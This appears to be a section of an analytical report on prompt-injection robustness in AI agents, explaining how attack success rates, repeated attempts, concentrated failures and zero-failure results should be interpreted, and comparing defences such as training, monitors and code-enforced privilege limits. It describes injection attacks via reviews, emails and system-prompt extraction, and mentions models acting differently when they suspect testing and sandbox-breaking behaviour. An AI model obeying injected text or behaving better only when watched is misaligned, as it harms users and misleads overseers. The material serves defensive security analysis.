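The choice of attacker also limits what the developer can find. GPT-Red generated GPT-5.6's training attacks and many of the tests. If GPT-Red rarely uses some technique, GPT-5.6 may get little practice against it and still do well on the tests. For jailbreaks, OpenAI addressed this problem in Astra's evaluation by taking half the static test prompts from an attacker that had contributed no training data. It described no such split for prompt injection. It has also retired the two older injection tests because recent models score so highly on them, so its internal results now depend more on GPT-Red. The Gray Swan test is valuable because its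 attacks come from elsewhere.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation, and jailbreaks. In the system card's tests, the attacker controls only one message. A dishonest seller might instead build a false story over several messages, or put an instruction in a product photograph. GPT-Red can already write some attacks of both kinds, so OpenAI could extend its training to cover them better. For now, GPT-5.6's robustness to text in a single message is weak evidence of how it would handle them.

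Outsiders can't easily check any of this. OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red to itself so that attackers can't use it, but that also means independent researchers can't run it on other models or examine all its attacks for missing techniques. They could try to build their own version from the published method, but few could afford a training run of that size. TechRepublic says that OpenAI's results need independent testing in other applications.

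OpenAI does not claim that its defenses stop every attack. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved", and the Atlas post calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to online scams. OpenAI says it aims to find attacks earlier, fix the weaknesses they exploit faster, and make attacks require more resources.

Whether that works depends on who finds an attack first. An early version of GPT-Red found that text imitating a model's reasoning could fool GPT-5.1, and OpenAI used this to make later models much more robust. But Ye and colleagues independently found the same class of attack at around the same time, without a training run on OpenAI's scale, and published it. A criminal could have found it too and used it secretly until OpenAI released a model that resisted it.

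## Why a rare failure still counts as a hole

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. A failure this rare still matters because an attacker chooses which injection to send and how many times to try. The same rate would be good for accidents such as parcels getting lost in the post, where nobody chooses which ones go missing.

### The rate belongs to a set of attacks

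A failure rate is an average over the attacks in a test, so one model can have different rates on different tests. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in four tests.

| Attacks | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 3.1% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | 3.77% |

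Anthropic measured the 3.1% by running the Gray Swan benchmark for its Claude Opus 5 system card. Gray Swan built the benchmark with British and American government institutes and several AI developers, as a successor to the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. People attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios, and the benchmark consists of 1,130 of their attacks that transferred well between models.

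An attacker given 15 attempts on this benchmark succeeds against Sol 20.0% of the time. In the Gray Swan test described earlier, from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the rate for the same model and number of attempts was 27.0%. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference, though the tests may also have differed in their settings.

Claude Mythos 5 varies even more. In Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards, 0.45% of attack attempts succeeded when it was writing code and 29.7% when it was using a browser. Different attackers produced the two sets of attacks, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. But someone who wants to hijack Mythos 5 would still prefer to attack it while it's using a browser.

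A model might also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The finding is not specific to prompt injection, but if a model is more careful in tests than in real use, its measured failure rate will be too low.

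### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p each time, and each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to two of Sol's rates and to the 0.2% that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

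| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 1,386 |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.5% | 346 |
| 3.77% | 31.9% | 97.9% | almost 100% | 18 |

If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, an attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Training that cuts p to a tenth therefore means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. That could seriously hinder a person typing messages by hand, but a program can send 1,386 messages in a few minutes unless somebody stops it.

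Ordinary users can supply attempts too. If 10,000 customers ask their assistants about the same kettle, a single malicious review gets 10,000 attempts. At a failure rate of 0.2%, about 20 of those customers would receive a recommendation for the rival shop.

### How people's attempts compare with the formula

Guo and colleagues collected data that can be used to test the assumption of independence. They paid 127 remote workers in the United States to attack GPT-5-Mini, its trained version GPT-5-Mini-R, and GPT-5-Mini-R with a monitor that checks its responses. The workers ranged in education from high school diplomas to PhDs. They attacked the models on 19 types of task from IH-Challenge and could revise their attacks as often as they liked.

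Besides their base pay, the workers competed for bounties. Each combination of a model and a task type usually had a $510 bounty, which everyone who succeeded at it split. Hard combinations therefore paid more per winner, and sharing a successful attack with others meant splitting the money with them.

The fourth column below applies the formula to the figures in the second and third.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Predicted success per task | Actual success per task |
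|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.84 | 1.5% | 39% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52.39 | 0.4% | 19% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 43.08 | 0.2% | 8% | 7.1% |

Training cut the success rate per attempt by almost three-quarters. The success rate per task fell by only about two-thirds, partly because people made 60% more attempts on the trained model. The monitor seems to have helped too, though the number of broken tasks only fell from about 31 to 19, and some of that drop could be luck.

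The formula overestimates success in every row. Rounding may explain the error in the last row, because a reported rate of 0.2% could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, which gives predictions of 6% to 10%. It can't explain the error in the middle row, because even a true rate of 0.35%, the lowest that rounds to 0.4%, would predict 17%, and the actual figure was 11.7%.

The likely reason is that some tasks were much easier to break than others. Suppose an attacker has ten tasks, and attacks succeed 20% of the time on one of them and never on the other nine. The average success rate is 2%. With 50 attempts per task, the formula predicts that the attacker will break 64% of the tasks. But the attacker will almost certainly break only the vulnerable one, which is 10% of the tasks.

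The same thing happens whenever the rates differ. Let pᵢ be the success rate on task i, and let p̄ be the average of these rates. Then:

average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ

The two sides are equal for k > 1 only if every task has the same rate. Differences in the number of attempts per task have a similar effect, because each extra attempt on a task adds less to the chance of success than the one before. Learning should have the opposite effect, since a person's fiftieth attempt is probably better than the first. In these results, the differences between tasks seem to have mattered more than learning.

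Attacks on Claude show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for strong attacks on that older model. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. For Claude Opus 5 on the newer benchmark, it predicts 3.0% within 15 attempts, and Anthropic reports 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicts 38%, but the actual rate was 20.0%.

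### Concentrated failures

Repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts, which is reassuring for a developer who wants to know how many targets will eventually be compromised. But if the failures are concentrated in a few places, the model is much weaker there than it is on average.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen, with an attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Without extra safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the successes would have been spread across about nine of them. In the scenario that the attacker broke, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, so an attacker who kept trying there would have an even chance of succeeding within nine attempts.

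Adding programs that scan incoming text for injections cut the overall rate to 0.25%, but the same number of scenarios, one, still failed.

The pattern was stronger in the browser test, which had 129 scenarios and allowed ten attempts at each. Opus 5 failed in 3.70% of attempts when it reasoned before acting, and all of those failures came from 11 scenarios, where attacks succeeded about 43% of the time. An attacker who knows which scenarios are weak will therefore succeed much more often than one who picks scenarios at random.

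Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had holes in most of the places tested. In the graphical-interface test described earlier, which VentureBeat also covers, attacks succeeded against 78.6% of targets within 200 attempts. If the test had 14 scenarios, as the later one did, attacks succeeded in 11 and failed all 200 times in each of the other three. The formula would have predicted success in all 14.

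A real attacker has to find weak scenarios by trying repeatedly. The search only has to succeed once, though, and the attacker can then reuse the attack that worked, as participants did in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. An average attack success rate doesn't reflect this, because it counts the thousandth attempt the same as the first.

Anthropic's coding test may also make Opus 5 look safer than it is, because the attacker practised on earlier models before sending its attacks to the new ones. Opus 5 failed in 0.56% of attempts, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8, but an attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better. Anthropic was still preparing a bounty programme for outsiders to attack Opus 5 when it published the card.

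### What zero successes can show

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

A short calculation shows how much a clean result can rule out. If an attack succeeds with probability p, then n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate high enough that a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

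- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, when p is small

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three estimates an upper bound on the failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials. For 129 scenarios, that is about 2.3%. The browser test is therefore good evidence that attacks break fewer than 2.3% of scenarios like these, but it can't distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 1%.

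The number of scenarios gives a safer bound than the number of attempts. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower the bound to 0.23%, but the ten attempts in each scenario aren't independent. The results without safeguards showed that when one attempt in a scenario fails, the next nine are more likely than average to fail too.

A tester would need about 6,000 independent trials without a successful attack to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 0.05%. Even then, the bound would apply only to attacks from the same source as those tested.

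*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* shows that an attacker can succeed after a long run of failures. The attacker sent ten attacks per round to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, to try to make it reveal secrets in its system prompt. One defence was a system prompt that gave itself top priority and the user's messages lower priority. Against this defence, the attacker got at most minor leaks for 246 rounds. After those 2,460 attacks, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 0.12% on the rate of serious leaks.

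The attacker got the secrets in round 247. All the other defences that relied on the model broke just as abruptly, the earliest in round 39 and the last in round 277. The attacks changed from round to round, so the early failures were weak evidence of how later attempts would go.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Those tests didn't rule out other weaknesses, such as the trouble early versions had with instructions in pasted text.

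### Behaviours that become rare but remain possible

A test can't show that the failure rate is exactly zero. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if training leaves a behaviour possible, however rare, some prompt can bring it out.

They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

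P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component and α is its weight. In the shop's case, P₋ might write like an assistant that takes orders from reviewers and P₊ like one that ignores them. Training makes α small. But the text of the prompt also affects which component the model's next words will resemble, because the model is in effect working out which of the two would have produced the text so far. An attacker can write sentences that are more probable under P₋. If each one is e^β times as probable under P₋ as under P₊, then after n sentences:

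odds of the bad component = α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

If α is 1 in 10,000 and each sentence is five times as probable under the bad component, that component's probability is 24% after five sentences, 61% after six and 98% after eight. If more training made α a hundred times smaller, the attacker would need only about three more sentences. The required length grows roughly as log(1/α)/β, so making a behaviour much rarer adds little to the attacker's work.

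The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The model really does behave like such a mixture, with α above zero.
- Each new sentence can go on favouring the bad component, however many came before.
- The bad component keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt contains.

None of these has to hold for a model with good injection training. A language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so some chance of a bad response remains. But the bad response might just be noise that no prompt can amplify, rather than the product of a coherent bad component that the attacker can strengthen.

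The second assumption is the most doubtful for prompt injection. In Wolf and colleagues' mathematics, the attacker's sentences are evidence about how the text will continue. If a model had learned to give text in a tool result no authority, a thousand malicious sentences there would be no evidence about whose instructions to follow. In the formula, β would be zero for tool results, so the odds would never change. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that injection training must leave holes, but it does explain why lowering a probability may protect a model much less than changing how the model treats untrusted text.

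### Forecasting failures from near misses

If a bad behaviour never appears in a test, a developer who only counts how often it appears learns very little. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test by estimating each query's probability of producing the behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. A developer with access to the model can calculate the chance of a particular response from its token probabilities, without waiting for the response to appear.

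They then look at the worst queries. Each probability p gets a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Jones and colleagues found that the highest score in a set of queries grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. A developer can therefore fit a line to the results of a small test and extend it to estimate the highest score in a larger set.

Suppose the shop's developer tests 100 reviews, and the most dangerous one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the assistant to recommend the rival shop. Among 1,000 reviews, the most dangerous has a chance of 1 in 1,000. If the line continues, each tenfold increase in reviews raises the score by the same amount:

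| Number of reviews | Chance for the most dangerous review |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 8.3% |

A test of 1,000 reviews would probably have produced no failures at all. The forecast nevertheless warns the developer that a shop with 100,000 reviews will have one that works about one time in 12. (Jones and colleagues fit the line to the highest scores within a single test, so they don't need two tests of different sizes.)

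The forecasts worked for sets of queries up to 1,000 times as large as the tests, on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry. But the method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. That is reasonable for millions of ordinary customers, and not for a seller who keeps rewriting a review until the injection in it works, because the seller is searching for the most dangerous review. For injections, such a forecast is best read as an estimate of what a developer will face before anyone starts searching for attacks that work.

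### Whether a low rate is enough

People who agree on the numbers still disagree about what an operator should do with them. When Wallace and colleagues published the instruction hierarchy in April 2024, Willison praised the paper's detail but objected that "improved" wasn't good enough. He wrote that if a developer lowers an attacker's chance of finding an exploit, the attacker will try harder until something works. The workers who attacked GPT-5-Mini-R did try harder, but the bounties gave them an incentive to do so.

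David C reaches a similar conclusion in an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A *confused deputy* is a program with special privileges that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he doesn't think anyone can remove the confusion. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

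He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Attackers knew about it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites came to depend on databases without protecting them. The proper fix became standard only after years of data leaks. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and prompt injection may have no proper fix.

The argument against calling training a *security boundary* is that a boundary should hold no matter how many times someone tries to cross it. A parameterised query, the remedy for SQL injection, meets this standard. With a trained model, each attempt has some chance of success, and the attacker decides how many to make.

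OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and aims to keep making attacks harder until users can trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. It doesn't promise to block every attack. Most companies survive even though they employ people whom a good scammer could fool.

This comparison supports OpenAI up to a point. If each attempt costs the attacker c, and each success is worth G, then an attack pays on average only if

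G > c / p

Halving p doubles the expected number of attempts per success, so a lower rate deters some attackers even though it never reaches zero. The lower rate also makes monitoring more useful. Suppose the operator detects 1% of failed attempts and blocks the attacker each time. An attacker whose attempts succeed 3.77% of the time will succeed before being blocked about 80% of the time. At a success rate of 0.05%, that chance drops to about 5%. Willison's objection is strongest when attempts take little effort and nobody monitors them.

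But a scam that fools one accountant may fail on the next, because people differ and the next one may also have heard about it. Copies of a model are identical, so an injection that works on one will often work on every other until the developer updates them all. The attacker can also practise on a private account first, so the failed attempts may never reach the monitor that protects the real target.

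A low attack success rate can still be a serious risk. Anthropic reported that 1% of attacks by an adaptive attacker succeeded, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* called that rate a meaningful risk and said the problem was not solved.

### Two agents with the same failure rate

Suppose a shop runs two agents on the same model, and injections succeed against each in 0.2% of attempts. One agent summarises product reviews for customers, and the other reads suppliers' emails and can pay invoices of up to $5,000. Each attempt costs an attacker $1 in time, accounts and the risk of being caught, so the first success against either agent costs $500 on average.

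A $500 attack on the summarising agent isn't worthwhile for a dishonest seller, who might make an extra $10 by getting the agent to leave the kettle's sticking lid out of its summary. OpenAI's approach therefore works well here, and insisting on a security boundary would only delay a useful product.

An attacker who targets the paying agent spends $500 to gain $5,000. Raising the attacker's cost would stop this attack only if the success rate fell below 0.02%, a tenth of its current level. Even that would not be enough if the failures are concentrated in one kind of email. An attacker who found a kind that works 7.5% of the time, as attacks did in the one scenario where Opus 5 failed, would pay about $13 for each further success. Willison and David C are right about this agent. The shop shouldn't let it pay strangers, however good its injection score is.

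A successful attack on the summarising agent does little damage only if nobody relies too heavily on its summaries. If it also summarised suppliers' emails, an injection could make it report that a supplier had changed its bank details, and an employee might then send the $5,000 by hand. And if a single malicious review reaches thousands of customers, the seller gets thousands of attempts for the price of one, so each success costs almost nothing. The harm to each customer would still be small, but the total might concern the shop.

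### Limits enforced outside the model

The shop could make the paying agent safer without improving the model by having the payment program refuse any account that isn't on a list of approved suppliers, and any total above $200 a day. An injection would succeed just as often as before, but the most it could do is send $200 a day to an approved supplier. The program checks these limits in ordinary code, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the email is.

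David C recommends limits like these over relying on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. He passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't order payments from the shop's account, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. OpenAI advises Atlas users to leave the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need, which has a similar effect.

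An agent that loses its privileges after reading an email can do less. For example, it can't pay legitimate invoices in that email. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) try to recover some of the lost usefulness by splitting the agent into two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't take actions. It can pass only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to a privileged model, which takes the actions and never reads the text.

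One of their examples is a shopping agent. For each product review, the quarantined model returns two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. An instruction to visit another shop can't get through, because it isn't a number. No injection attack succeeded in their three case studies, which also included a calendar agent and an agent that fixes bugs.

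A malicious review can still contain false information within those limits. It might get the quarantined model to give a bad kettle 10 out of 10, and the agent might then buy it. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of misleading information from their definition of prompt injection. The hole remains, but the attacker can use it only to shift a score, and the customer can lose at most the price of a kettle.

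A limit enforced in code also protects only against what it checks for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses*, the only defence that held by itself was a filter that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt, and it let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the test counted a leak only when a response contained a secret, the bot's name or a run of words copied from the prompt, which is almost exactly what the filter blocks. A response that encoded the secret would have got past both the filter and the scoring. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells a tool for checking such defences. Their advice to keep secrets out of the prompt is safer than relying on the filter, because the model then has no secret to reveal.

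Anthropic's strongest safeguards for Opus 5 fall between a trained model and a limit in code in reliability. One layer scans what comes in and another blocks dangerous actions on the way out, so an attack has to get past both. If each layer missed 1% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.01% would get through. But unlike a $200 spending limit, both layers depend on judging whether something looks dangerous, so an attacker can search for cases that both get wrong.
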